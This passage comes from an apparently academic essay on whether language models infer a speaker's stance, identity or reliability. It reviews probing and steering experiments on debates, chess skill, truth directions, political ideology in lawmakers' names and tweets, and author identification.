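A fair test needs texts for which counting words and tracking positions lead to different predictions. Following Niven and Kao's balanced examples, researchers can write pairs of texts that use nearly the same words but differ in who said what. They can then compare the probabilities a base model gives to the words that depend on stance.

Suppose the shopkeeper and Ms Okafor take turns arguing about the road charge. The shopkeeper has said "charge" three times, and Ms Okafor has said "tax" three times. The paired texts differ only in whose name comes before the final turn. With the preferences invented earlier, a predictor that pools everyone's words gives "charge" a probability of 0.5 in both texts. A predictor that tracks each speaker's words separately gives it about 0.8 when the shopkeeper has the final turn and 0.2 when Ms Okafor does.

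A network could also pass this test by copying the word that followed the same name earlier. To prevent this, the final turn should call for a loaded word that neither speaker has used. For example, the turn might stop just before the shopkeeper says whether "polluters" or "motorists" will pay.

**Quoted and negated words.** A supporter says that opponents have called the scheme a tax on work, a tax on care and a tax on the sick, and is about to name the scheme in their own voice. A predictor that counts all the words as the speaker's own puts the odds at 64 to 1 that the speaker is an opponent, and gives "charge", the supporters' usual word, a probability of only 0.21. A predictor that tracks positions should give it close to 0.8. In the paired text, the speaker uses the same phrases sincerely. Negation causes a similar problem, as in "It is simply false that the charge will empty the high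 street".

BERT failed on Niven and Kao's negated claims, which are close to this test, but it was a classifier fine-tuned to choose between warrants. A network that tracks positions might also be partly misled by related words. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which putting "airplane" before "I want to become a" made BERT more likely to predict "pilot". They also cite evidence that larger models still give higher probability to words related to the context when they shouldn't. Researchers should therefore measure how far the probability moves between the paired texts, rather than record only a pass or a fail.

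**New loaded words.** In a debate about an invented harbour scheme, supporters call it "the Hallam plan" and opponents call it "Part 9". Neither name sounds favourable or unfavourable, and the network has learned nothing about them in training. The network reads speeches from both sides, then one by a new speaker who praises the scheme and is about to name it. A predictor that relies on associations from training would have no basis for favouring either name, while one that tracks positions should predict "Hallam". The new speaker's reasons should share no distinctive words with those of earlier supporters, because the network could otherwise predict the name by matching words within the prompt.

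If the model's training text is public, researchers can also check that the debate is new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes OLMoTrace, a tool that finds the longest stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. Feger and colleagues ran a loosely similar test on unseen datasets, but their models had to recognise arguments rather than tell the sides apart.

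The prompt begins by stating who believes what. In an imaginary town, the Reds want the church bells rung at night to guide the fishing boats, and the Greys want silence so their children can sleep. Anna is a Red and Tomas is a Grey. The paired text swaps the names in that last sentence and changes nothing else. A predictor that doesn't use that sentence will make the same predictions for both texts, no matter how many words it counts in the speeches that follow.

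In the easiest version, the question is what Tomas thinks of the bells. A network could answer by copying the words near "Greys", and the experiments with invented languages suggest that networks may rely heavily on such local patterns when the material is new. A harder version introduces a proposal that the opening doesn't mention, such as a foghorn on the pier. A network that connects Tomas with the Greys' reason for wanting silence should predict that he will object to the foghorn too, and that Anna will object instead when the names are swapped.

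## Inferring the speaker from the text

A network that predicts the shopkeeper's speech could use three kinds of fact about the speaker: identity, group membership (such as a shared party, trade or home town), and reliability. Reliability is how often the speaker's statements are true or, more loosely, how good the speaker is at whatever the text records. All three can be latent variables because the text need not state them.

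Some facts about the speaker help a predictor more than others. By the limit worked out earlier, knowing which of two equally likely groups the speaker belongs to saves at most 1 bit over the whole text, while knowing which of 8,000 equally likely residents is speaking can save almost 13. None of these facts is the same as the speaker's stance. Most shopkeepers in the town may oppose the road charge, but this one supports it, so a network that inferred only "shopkeeper" would predict the wrong stance.

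A network can infer who is speaking from the speaker's arguments, style or topic. For example, it could recognise a cyclist at a meeting by topic if she keeps mentioning her bicycle. Recognising people by style or topic doesn't require understanding the positions in a debate, so a network that identifies the speaker correctly may not have understood them.

### Authors known only by their beliefs

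Andreas's miniature encyclopedia is the clearest case because its articles contain only statements from set A, set B or both, with no style or topic to help identify the author. Andreas trained an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the articles without author labels.

The probe's 98% accuracy on new articles after only five tokens is about the highest possible. Suppose that the two sets are equally large and share no statements, and that each statement is one token. An author who believes everything will draw the first five statements from a single set with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, and will then be indistinguishable from an author who believes only that set. One author in three believes everything, so the best possible guesser is wrong 1/3 × 1/16 = 2.1% of the time.

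Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for set A. Of the text it then produced, 89% was typical of authors who believe only set A, 11% was typical of authors who believe everything, and none was typical of authors who believe only set B.

The experiment shows that next-token prediction can teach a network to distinguish authors by their beliefs and generate text consistent with those beliefs. Nothing in the articles marked which statements belonged together, so the network had to learn the two sets from the text. But the network was recurrent, and a transformer would have less need to store the author's type because it can access the earlier statements directly.

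The design also leaves out much of what makes real speakers hard to infer. If the sets share nothing, every statement in the encyclopedia is evidence about its author, whereas most sentences in a speech aren't evidence about the speaker. The beliefs in a set also have no logical connection, so a program with two lists could identify the author by checking which lists the article drew on. The test articles used the same statements as the training articles, so the experiment can't show what the network would predict a believer in set A would say about something new.

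### Extending a speaker's record to a new question

Joshi, Rando and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). Invented agents wrote equations using four invented operators, each with a true meaning and a false one. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, a reliable agent will usually combine 3 and 2 to get 5, and an unreliable one will usually get 1. The researchers trained a small transformer on the equations, each beginning with the agent's name. Four of the seven agents used only three of the operators in training, and the researchers tested what the network would predict for them on the fourth.

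The network's predictions for a newcomer depended on the other three agents. In one version, two were reliable on every operator and the third on none. The network then predicted true answers from the newcomer who had been reliable so far, and false answers from the one who had been unreliable. In the other version, each of the three was reliable on only two operators, with little overlap. The predictions showed no clear pattern, and the network even predicted false answers from the most reliable newcomer, because the agent most like that newcomer had got the fourth operator wrong.

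The same should hold for positions. A network can predict what a supporter of the road charge will say about a tax on office parking if, in its training text, people who support one usually support the other. If opinions on the two were unrelated, no predictor could do this from the stance alone. The arithmetic experiment is easier than a debate in one way, though, because every equation included the agent's name, so the network only had to learn what sort of agent each name stood for.

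Joshi and colleagues then trained probes on the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. Whichever agent was writing, the probes could recover both the true answer and the false one. For the least reliable newcomer, they recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96% of the time, compared with 48% and 25% for control probes tested on the answer to an unrelated operation. The network had apparently computed what both kinds of agent would write and then selected between them, which is close to a literal version of the weighted average in premise 2.

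### The sentiment neuron

Product reviews, like the articles in Andreas's encyclopedia, are short texts by people who contradict one another but are mostly consistent with themselves. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Sutskever later argued that predicting the next token well means understanding what produced it.

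The training text did not include star ratings, yet one of the network's 4,096 units tracked the reviewer's verdict. On film reviews from another site, IMDB, a single threshold on that unit separated favourable from unfavourable reviews with 92.3% accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.9%, so that one unit held nearly all the information the network retained about the verdict.

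The researchers also fixed the unit at a high or low value while the network generated text. High values generally produced favourable reviews and low values unfavourable ones. However, one review meant to be negative begins "Great little item", followed by a complaint that the product is hard to attach to a crib. Radford and colleagues suggest that such exceptions may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

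A reviewer's verdict on a product is a stance, so the sentiment neuron is an early example of a network inferring a stance from ordinary text. Radford and colleagues tentatively suggest that it emerged because the verdict probably helps a great deal in predicting the rest of a review. This explanation matches premises 2 and 3.

But the network didn't need to represent the reviewers' reasons. A classifier using sequences of up to three words scored 91.9% on the same film reviews. On Yelp business reviews, one using sequences of up to five words scored 95.6%, compared with 95.2% for the network's full state. The result was surprising in 2017 because the unit arose without labelled examples, while these classifiers learned from them. Still, reviewers tend to state their verdicts in phrases like "waste of money", and counting such phrases is nearly always enough to tell whether a review is positive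 or negative.

The unit also tracked local sentiment within a review. Radford and colleagues did not test concessions, but one such as "I grant that the fabric is lovely" would presumably raise the unit's value even in a negative review. If so, the unit tracked the tone of the current passage at least as much as the reviewer's overall verdict.

### Skill in chess games

Chess transcripts contain only moves, so a network can't recognise a strong player by vocabulary. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen trained small transformers to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million online games, which were in standard notation and left out the players' ratings. Karvonen then tried to read White's skill from the models' activations.

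Between turns 25 and 35, a probe on the larger network distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe scored 69.3% on a network with random weights, so part of the signal is available without training the network. The test left out players rated between those thresholds, who are the majority. When a probe estimated the rating itself, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a random network.

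Steering gave more striking results. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference as a direction for skill. The network then played thousands of games against the lowest level of Stockfish, a chess program:

| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% won | 72.3% | 11.9% |
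| After 20 random moves | 16.7% won | 43.2% | 5.9% |

To explain the second row, Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves look like the work of weak players, so the network goes on to predict weak play. Adding the skill direction multiplied its wins by 2.6, so it could play better than it did. If language models treat debates the same way, they should predict more weak arguments when a transcript opens with weak ones, even when they could produce better ones.

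Strong players differ from weak ones mainly in the quality of their moves, though also in something like style, such as their choice of opening. Inferring their skill is therefore a closer parallel to judging a speaker by the arguments than the sentiment neuron is. Skill was easiest to read at the network's last layer, and the position of the pieces at a somewhat earlier one. Karvonen guesses from this that the network computes a range of possible moves while it estimates the player's skill, then uses the estimate to select a move. Joshi and colleagues arrived at a similar account for true and false answers.

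### Where a direction for truth could come from

Some experiments described earlier relied on a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Nobody labels the training text as true or false, so it is not obvious why next-token prediction should produce such a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that it arises because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

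Their simplest example is a text that makes two factual claims, one after the other. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both have answers picked at random. A network that works out from the first claim whether the text is truthful can predict the second answer better. If the number of possible answers is very large, the average saving on that answer is the entropy of ρ:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

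This is 1 bit when half the texts are truthful, 0.08 bits when 99% are, and 0.011 bits when 99.9% are.

The researchers trained small transformers on such texts. When 99% of the texts were truthful, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but it then still predicted the correct second answer even after a false first claim. A linear probe could separate truthful texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network's predictions became less confident after a falsehood. The separation took longer to appear with 99.9% truthful texts and never appeared when every text was truthful.

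This supports premise 3 and suggests that networks learn common regularities before rarer ones. However, this case is easier than a debate because the reduction in loss is concentrated in the few false texts, where a confident wrong prediction greatly increases the loss. The network also had almost nothing else left to learn once it had memorised the facts.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a one-layer network can do this. When the network processes a claim, it adds the answer it has memorised to the answer in the text, with opposite signs. If the two match, they largely cancel, leaving only small numbers. The next step rescales the numbers to a fixed overall size, which magnifies everything left, including the prediction for the second claim. If the two answers differ, they don't cancel, and the larger numbers left over make that prediction relatively weak. So "true" here means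 only that the text matches what the network has memorised, which is whatever its training text stated most often.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2% of the events mentioned as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that talks did not take place counts as false. The figures may therefore show only that denials occur together.

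Ravfogel and colleagues ran a better test on a real model, giving Llama 3 8B short sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer in the next sentence was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the direction for truth to the activations raised that probability again. The true and false sentences differed only in the language they named, so the model could not have used style or topic to tell them apart and must have responded to what they asserted. It is less clear whether the model inferred an unreliable speaker, since it may just have been continuing a list of errors.

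Stylistic cues are harder to exclude from natural questions. Joshi and colleagues asked Alpaca, a 2023 instruction-tuned model, questions about common misconceptions. A probe could predict whether the answer would be truthful from the activations for the question alone, with an F1 score of about 0.65. The researchers think the probe was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

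A direction for truth would be of limited use for following a debate. It could help a network predict that a speaker who gets the traffic figures wrong will also get the bus timetable wrong. But the network has no memorised answer to whether the town should charge drivers, so comparing speeches with memorised facts won't distinguish supporters from opponents.

### Political alignment in online conversations

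Lee and colleagues found that people on Debate.org reveal their politics even when discussing something else. They also collected comments from Reddit, where users don't declare a party. They therefore chose 1,000 people from a conservative forum and 1,000 from a Democratic one, including only those whose comments other members had, on average, voted up. To test this way of assigning a party, five of the researchers guessed which forum 50 comments came from and were right 85% of the time.

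They then gathered up to 100 recent comments by each person in other forums, and asked GPT-4o to guess the person's party and state its confidence. From one person's comments in one non-political forum, it scored 0.606, against 0.5 for random guessing. When they kept only the most confident guesses for each person, the score rose to 0.799, close to the 0.829 for political forums.

Lee and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with conventional classifiers trained on labelled texts from the same sites. The scores for single texts help to show what kind of evidence GPT-4o was using:

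| Texts | Best conventional classifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, politics | 0.623 | 0.711 |
| Debate.org, other subjects | 0.612 | 0.619 |
| Reddit, politics | 0.659 | 0.776 |
| Reddit, other subjects | 0.579 | 0.606 |

GPT-4o clearly outperforms the classifiers on political texts, where the argument itself can reveal the speaker's party. On other subjects the lead nearly disappears, and on Debate.org logistic regression on word counts does about as well. GPT-4o could be following political arguments and relying on vocabulary elsewhere, or it may just have learned more loaded words, since it was trained on far more political writing than the classifiers.

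To find the most informative words, the researchers averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts containing each word. "Tax", "abortion" and "climate" were among the highest, as were "Tesla" in forums about cars and "Taylor Swift" in forums about music. Words such as "penny", "foods" and "car" ranked low. Democrats mentioned Taylor Swift far more often than Republicans did, so the topic alone is a clue to the speaker's party.

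Both parties used "abortion" about equally often in debates about health, so the word alone doesn't indicate the speaker's party, and GPT-4o must have used something in the surrounding text. That could be the argument or another loaded word nearby, and an average over whole texts can't distinguish the two.

### Naming the author

Knowing exactly who is writing also helps prediction. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate GPT-2 from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. Some of this advantage may come from topic, since novelists return to the same subjects. But the researchers also used the method to confirm that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth Oz book, which the publisher had credited to L. Frank Baum. The setting alone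 could not explain that result, because both writers wrote about Oz.

Current models can name authors without any such preparation. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text with no list of candidates, writing samples or web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020, none of which had been public. It also named the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Accuracy depended on how much of the author's writing was in the training data.

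These figures don't separate style from topic, since the narrow subject of a paper can limit the likely authors of its review to a few specialists. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from unpublished drafts, from things she wrote in high school and from genres in which she had never published, which suggests that the model used more than topic. Her tests were informal, though, and the model may have relied on her opinions as much as her prose.

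If a network recognises that a column is by a famous author such as Piper, it can infer her position from what she has written elsewhere about the same issue, rather than from the column's argument. Accurately predicting what a well-known politician will say next is therefore poor evidence that the network has inferred the politician's position from the debate. Predicting what the shopkeeper will say is a fairer test, because the shopkeeper has presumably published nothing.

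Another limitation is that Lee, Desai and their colleagues all asked models directly about the speaker, and a model's answer can differ from what its activations contain. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows this with six open models and a set of German texts, some by people and some by AI. Probes could tell the two kinds apart well, as could classifiers based on short sequences of words. The models could not do so when asked, and often rated the human texts as more likely to be by AI. Further training as assistants made their answers worse on average.

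So a model that gives the wrong party may still contain the information needed to get it right. GPT-4o's correct answers show that it can infer a speaker's party when asked, but not that it does so while predicting the next sentence of a debate. To test that, researchers need to probe the model for party and ideology, and steer it, on text that includes no question about the speaker.

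## Representing the speaker's stance

Researchers who look for a speaker's stance inside a network need speakers whose positions they can check. Most have chosen American politicians, whose parties and votes are on public record. So their experiments mostly concern where a speaker generally falls between left and right, which is broader than a stance on one question such as a road charge.

### Lawmakers' names

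Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, three instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters each. They prompted each model for a statement by each of 552 politicians, covering everyone who sat in the US Congress of 2019 to 2021 plus the president. They began the model's reply with "In 2019", the politician's name and "said that", and recorded the activations at that point, before the model had written any of the statement.

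They then tried to predict each lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score from the activations. Political scientists compute these scores from votes in Congress, placing lawmakers who often vote together close to each other on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Llama 2's attention is divided into 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The researchers trained a separate linear probe on each head using half of the lawmakers and tested it on the other half.

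The best heads put the unseen lawmakers in roughly the right order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one, was 0.854 for Llama 2, 0.846 for Mistral and 0.861 for Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised these figures to between 0.864 and 0.885. Probes that could learn curved relationships did hardly any better.

With about a thousand probes per model, some will do well by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore shuffled the scores among the lawmakers and trained the probes again, which gave a correlation of about 0.15. That is close to what the best of a thousand probes should get by chance with this many lawmakers.

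Shuffling the scores resembles the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, in which a probe learns labels assigned to words at random. Each word keeps its random label during testing, so a powerful probe can score well by memorising. If the probe does much better on the real labels, the difference probably comes from the activations. Memorising doesn't help in the lawmaker experiment because the test lawmakers are new, so the probe's results on shuffled scores measure only luck. Neither kind of control can show whether a probe detects ideology or something correlated with it, such as party.

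The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets without further training. For each of 400 outlets, the researchers began the model's reply with the outlet's name and "reported that". The probes' predictions correlated with human analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

### What a name supplies

None of these prompts contains an argument, so they raise the same problem as texts by famous authors. A network could have learned Kamala Harris's party, or the slant of Fox News, the way it learned the capital of France.

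Party alone could produce most of the correlation. Suppose that the two parties are the same size and that every Democrat's score is to the left of every Republican's, which is nearly true of recent Congresses. A probe that always detected the party, and ordered the members of each party at random, would have a rank correlation of 0.75. If its rank correlation within each party is r, the overall figure is

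0.75 + 0.25r

Llama 2's 0.854 then corresponds to an r of about 0.42. So the activations seem to distinguish moderates from hardliners in the same party, but much less well than 0.854 suggests. Even this ordering within a party could come from the senators' names, because newspapers often describe senators such as Joe Manchin as moderates.

In the Brown University thesis *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) measured how much the name alone contributes. Nourji asked three models to spell each lawmaker's name backwards, a task unrelated to politics, and trained probes on the activations as before. Nourji also repeated the original experiment with 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999 to 2004. The table gives the rank correlation for the best head.

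| Prompt | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by a US lawmaker | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US lawmaker's name backwards | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Statement by a member of the European Parliament | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

For Llama 2, the spelling task gave a correlation of 0.771, slightly higher than party alone would give. The objection about names is therefore largely right. The result also illustrates a general weakness of probes, which can detect information that a network doesn't need for its task. Reversing the letters of a politician's name doesn't require knowing the politician's party, but the probe still detects the party.

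The low European scores fit the same explanation, because English-language text probably mentions most of these politicians far less often than it mentions members of Congress. The age of the data is not the main cause, since US lawmakers from the same years scored between 0.80 and 0.87. Nourji points out that the European left and right may also differ from their American counterparts, and that much of the writing about these politicians is in other languages.

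### From names to essays

Steering shows that the political direction affects more than names. Kim and colleagues asked the models for statements on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control, and began each reply with "Regarding [issue], I believe that". While the model wrote, they pushed the activations of the most predictive heads along the directions that the probes had learned from lawmakers. They varied the strength of the push and the number of heads, producing 1,134 statements. GPT-4o rated the politics of each one on a seven-point scale. Its ratings of 21 statements had earlier closely matched the average ratings of ten people from across the political spectrum.

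When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between the steering and the essay's slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. These effects are moderate, and the researchers could not have steered much harder, because fewer than 40% of the essays were coherent beyond the range they used.

Steering sometimes changed the model's reasons but not its stance. The researchers gave Llama 2 a neutral summary of the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 US law promoting nuclear power that passed after the model's training data ended. The model supported the act when steered to the left, because it would reduce greenhouse gas emissions and help communities harmed by pollution, and also when steered to the right, because it would make the US less dependent on Russia and China.

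We would expect this if the direction affects positions, which include reasons, and not only stances. But this is only one example, and the unsteered essay already mentioned both climate change and foreign suppliers, so steering may only have changed the emphasis.

Unlike probe scores alone, steering can also show which of the heads that contain political information affect the output. In Llama 2, a head in layer 26 predicted lawmakers' scores with a correlation of 0.840, almost as well as the best head, in layer 15. Yet steering only heads in layers 22 and above had no effect on the essays' slant (a correlation of −0.022), while steering only the earlier heads had a clear effect (0.540).

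### Tweets from members of Congress

The steering experiments start with politics and examine the words that result, but to predict the shopkeeper's speech, a network must first infer the speaker's politics from the words. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) comes closer to testing this inference, using 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress. Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the text of each tweet and trained a probe at every layer to predict the author's party from the activations at the last token.

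Tam scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing would score 0.5. The probe at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.945, and 0.935 on tweets left out of its training. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time.

The gap between these figures is smaller than it looks. If each party's scores follow a bell curve, the separation Tam reports would allow the probe to classify about 83% to 87% of tweets correctly, even though its AUC is 0.945. The probe also learned from well over 100,000 labelled tweets, while the model answered without any such training. The model may well contain more information about party than its answers show, but part of the gap probably comes from what the probe learned from the labels.

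Tam reports no baseline that uses only word counts, so it is also unclear what the probe detected or how much the network's processing adds. Word counts alone can identify the party of over 90% of speakers in Congress when the texts are long enough, though they would do worse on tweets.

Tam also does not report keeping each author's tweets together when dividing the data for training and testing. With hundreds of tweets per member on average, a random split would put nearly every member in both sets. The probe could then learn to recognise individual members by their slogans, districts or habits. Tam gives Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus" tweet as an example of one with no partisan signal, but a probe trained on his earlier Festivus tweets could learn to associate the phrase with Republicans. Training on some members and testing on others, as Kim and colleagues did with names,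 would prevent this.

### Why weak early layers do not rule out word counts

The probes' AUC was only between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, but it had passed 0.92 by layer 14. One might take this as evidence against shallow statistics, because if loaded words were enough to identify the party, it should already be obvious in the earliest layers, where the network handles individual words.

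However, the probe uses only the activations at the last token. Before the first round of attention, they contain information only about that token, which could be a full stop or the end of a web link. Even if a tweet used the word "tax" five times, a probe at this stage could not detect the word.

Attention then brings in information from earlier tokens over several layers. A network that only counted loaded words would show the same rise in AUC, because it has to collect the words before counting them. It may also need a few layers to combine tokens into words, and words into loaded phrases such as "death tax". A better test would train a classifier on all the words in the tweet, or on the earliest activations averaged over every token, and compare it with the probe at layer 18.

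Tam's analysis of the partisan direction does not rule out such cues. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here 64 from 32,768). Of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party, five had a clear political theme. One responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another was about voting rights, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic.

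Tam argues that such features resemble political talking points more than word statistics. But talking points come with stock phrases, so a network could detect them without following anyone's argument.

### A good probe can be a poor guide to the network

Tam also tried a simpler direction, from the average activations for Democratic tweets to the average for Republican ones, but its AUC was only 0.715. Tam takes the gap between this and the trained probe's AUC as a sign that the network represents partisanship in several dimensions. That may be true, but the gap does not establish it, because the trained probe also uses a single direction.

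Suppose a network has two relevant activations. The first is a party signal (1 for Republicans and −1 for Democrats) plus a topic score, and the second is the topic score alone. The average Republican and Democratic tweets differ only in the first activation, so the simpler method uses only that one. If the topic scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, they obscure most of the party signal, and the AUC is about 0.68. A trained probe can subtract the second activation from the first and separate the parties perfectly, even though the second activation alone contains no information about party.

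A direction that works well for detection may work badly for steering. In the same example, moving the activations along the trained probe's direction would raise the first number and lower the second, so it would change the topic score along with the party signal.

### Pushing and removing the partisan direction

Tam steered the model at layer 18 on 150 prompts about contested issues, with pushes 15% to 30% as long as the activations. Some results were as expected. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer health system when pushed towards the Democrats, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed towards the Republicans. On the minimum wage, it cited a study from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, under the Democratic push and one from the libertarian Cato Institute under the Republican push. It also gave real politicians quotations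 that Tam could not trace.

Other results were less orderly. When pushed towards the Democrats, the model generated a statement, attributed to Barack Obama, that packing the Supreme Court would be a "grave threat" to democracy. When pushed towards the Republicans, it generated text describing court-packing as a power grab by Trump, followed by an argument that a court with 13 justices would be constitutional. In recent years, proposals to enlarge the court have come from Democrats, so both pushes produced roughly the opposite of the party's usual position. Tam describes the changes across the 150 prompts as systematic but gives examples rather than a success rate.

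Ablation, the opposite test, removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction. If the network depended on that direction for partisan content, its output should then become neutral. A prompt about Bernie Sanders did produce a plain biographical description, but "Medicare for All would" continued with "be a step back for patient care", and the completion about repealing Obamacare still leaned left.

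Tam suggests that the lean may lie partly in other directions, that later layers may restore it, or that it may be spread throughout the network. A simpler possibility is that the neutral point between the parties is not at zero. Ablation sets the partisan component to zero, so in that case it could move the activations towards one party.

Successful steering shows only that the network responds when we push its activations along a direction, and that push may be much stronger than anything ordinary text produces. If opposite pushes have opposite effects, the effects don't come merely from damaging the network, but it might still make little use of the direction when nobody intervenes.

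Ehrlich and colleagues intervened more naturally by replacing belief states with ones from other sequences. For debates, the most relevant test would be to remove the direction while the network processes a real speech and measure the log loss. If the network uses the direction to track the speaker's stance, the loss should rise at words such as "charge" and "tax" but hardly change at "the".

### One direction or many

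The probes for lawmakers and tweets each produced a single direction because the researchers labeled each example with a single score or party. American politicians' views on taxes, guns and abortion are so closely correlated that such data may reveal only one direction, even if the network has several. Other questions produce different alliances. An environmentalist may argue for a road charge because it would reduce the number of cars, and a free-market economist may argue for it because it would make drivers pay for scarce road space.

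Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, looked for four directions instead of one:

- **economic:** equality or markets;
- **diplomatic:** the world or the nation;
- **civil:** liberty or authority;
- **social:** progress or tradition.

Researchers had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, then looked for each direction in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes classified new statements of the same kind with average accuracies of 92% to 96%.

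The directions became more distinct in later layers. At layer 8 of a Llama model, one of the three methods gave directions for economic equality and civil authority with a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This is surprising because the researchers classed equality as left-leaning and authority as right-leaning. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17.

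The researchers conclude that the model does not distinguish the two concepts in its early layers but does in later ones. But this method finds the direction along which paired statements differ most, and in an early layer that direction could reflect GPT-4o's style. Statements from an online political quiz and a media-bias test provide better evidence for several directions, because the separate probes remained accurate on them while a single left–right probe did worse.

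Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, found signs of both a general component and narrower ones. Training a model on right-leaning answers about race also moves its answers on the economy to the right. To find out why, the researchers trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on each of six topics and compared the activations of individual neurons, the units that process information between rounds of attention.

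About 4.35% of neurons, which the researchers called general political neurons, differed strongly between the two versions on all six topics. Another 0.65% were topic-specific. When the researchers copied the general neurons' activations from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved to the right on every topic. Copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly affected answers on their own topic. Keeping the general neurons fixed during training reduced the spread to other topics by 20% on average.

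The two groups are less distinct than their names suggest, because the researchers' formula would count a neuron that mattered for five of the six topics as topic-specific. The experiment also concerns the opinions a model gives as its own after extra training, and a network might use different neurons to track the opinions of a speaker whose words it is reading.

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Tianyi Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions that predict lawmakers' voting scores. The directions carried over well to detecting political bias in text, but less well to simulating how people would vote. Zhang suggests that the model has several partly separate political structures. The result is only indirect evidence of this, because the two tasks also differ in difficulty.

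Nourji also tested the models on European politics, ranking each model's attention heads by how well they predicted American lawmakers' scores and again by how well they predicted European ones. The two rankings had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 when one of them came from the spelling task. So the same heads tend to carry political information in both cases. But Nourji trained new probes for Europe, so the directions within those heads could differ.

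Kim and colleagues tested the American directions themselves on 411 parties in other countries. The overall correlation with the parties' left–right scores was 0.531. It was 0.916 in Australia and 0.883 in Canada, but negative in some countries. Each national figure is based on only a few parties.

A broad left–right direction that also works in Canada could help a network make a first guess about a stranger's views. It wouldn't be enough to determine the shopkeeper's stance on a road charge, since someone of either party might support one. The network would need a narrower representation of that stance, which for a local dispute it might have to work out from the speech itself.

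### What a persona changes

A network that represents positions should store both a label such as "liberal" and the judgements that go with it. Kozlowski and colleagues looked for these judgements by telling Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. Under each instruction, they asked it about 9,493 common words and recorded its activations for each one. They also built 33 axes from contrasting words, such as good–bad and soft–hard.

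With no persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (r = .02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (r = .75), and under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were also closer to "good" (r = .79).

Approving of one's own side takes very little understanding of its views, but other axes changed too. Under the conservative persona, "hard" became more closely aligned with "good" and "strong". "Collective" was aligned with "good" and "successful" under the liberal persona but had almost no relation to either under the conservative one.

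A simple label could not have caused these changes. Suppose that the persona added the same fixed list of numbers, a "liberal" marker, to the activations for every word. Each axis is a difference between the activations for opposite words, so the marker would cancel out:

(good + marker) − (bad + marker) = good − bad

If the persona had affected every word in the same way, the axes and the angles between them would be the same under both personas. The angles changed, so the persona must have affected different words differently.

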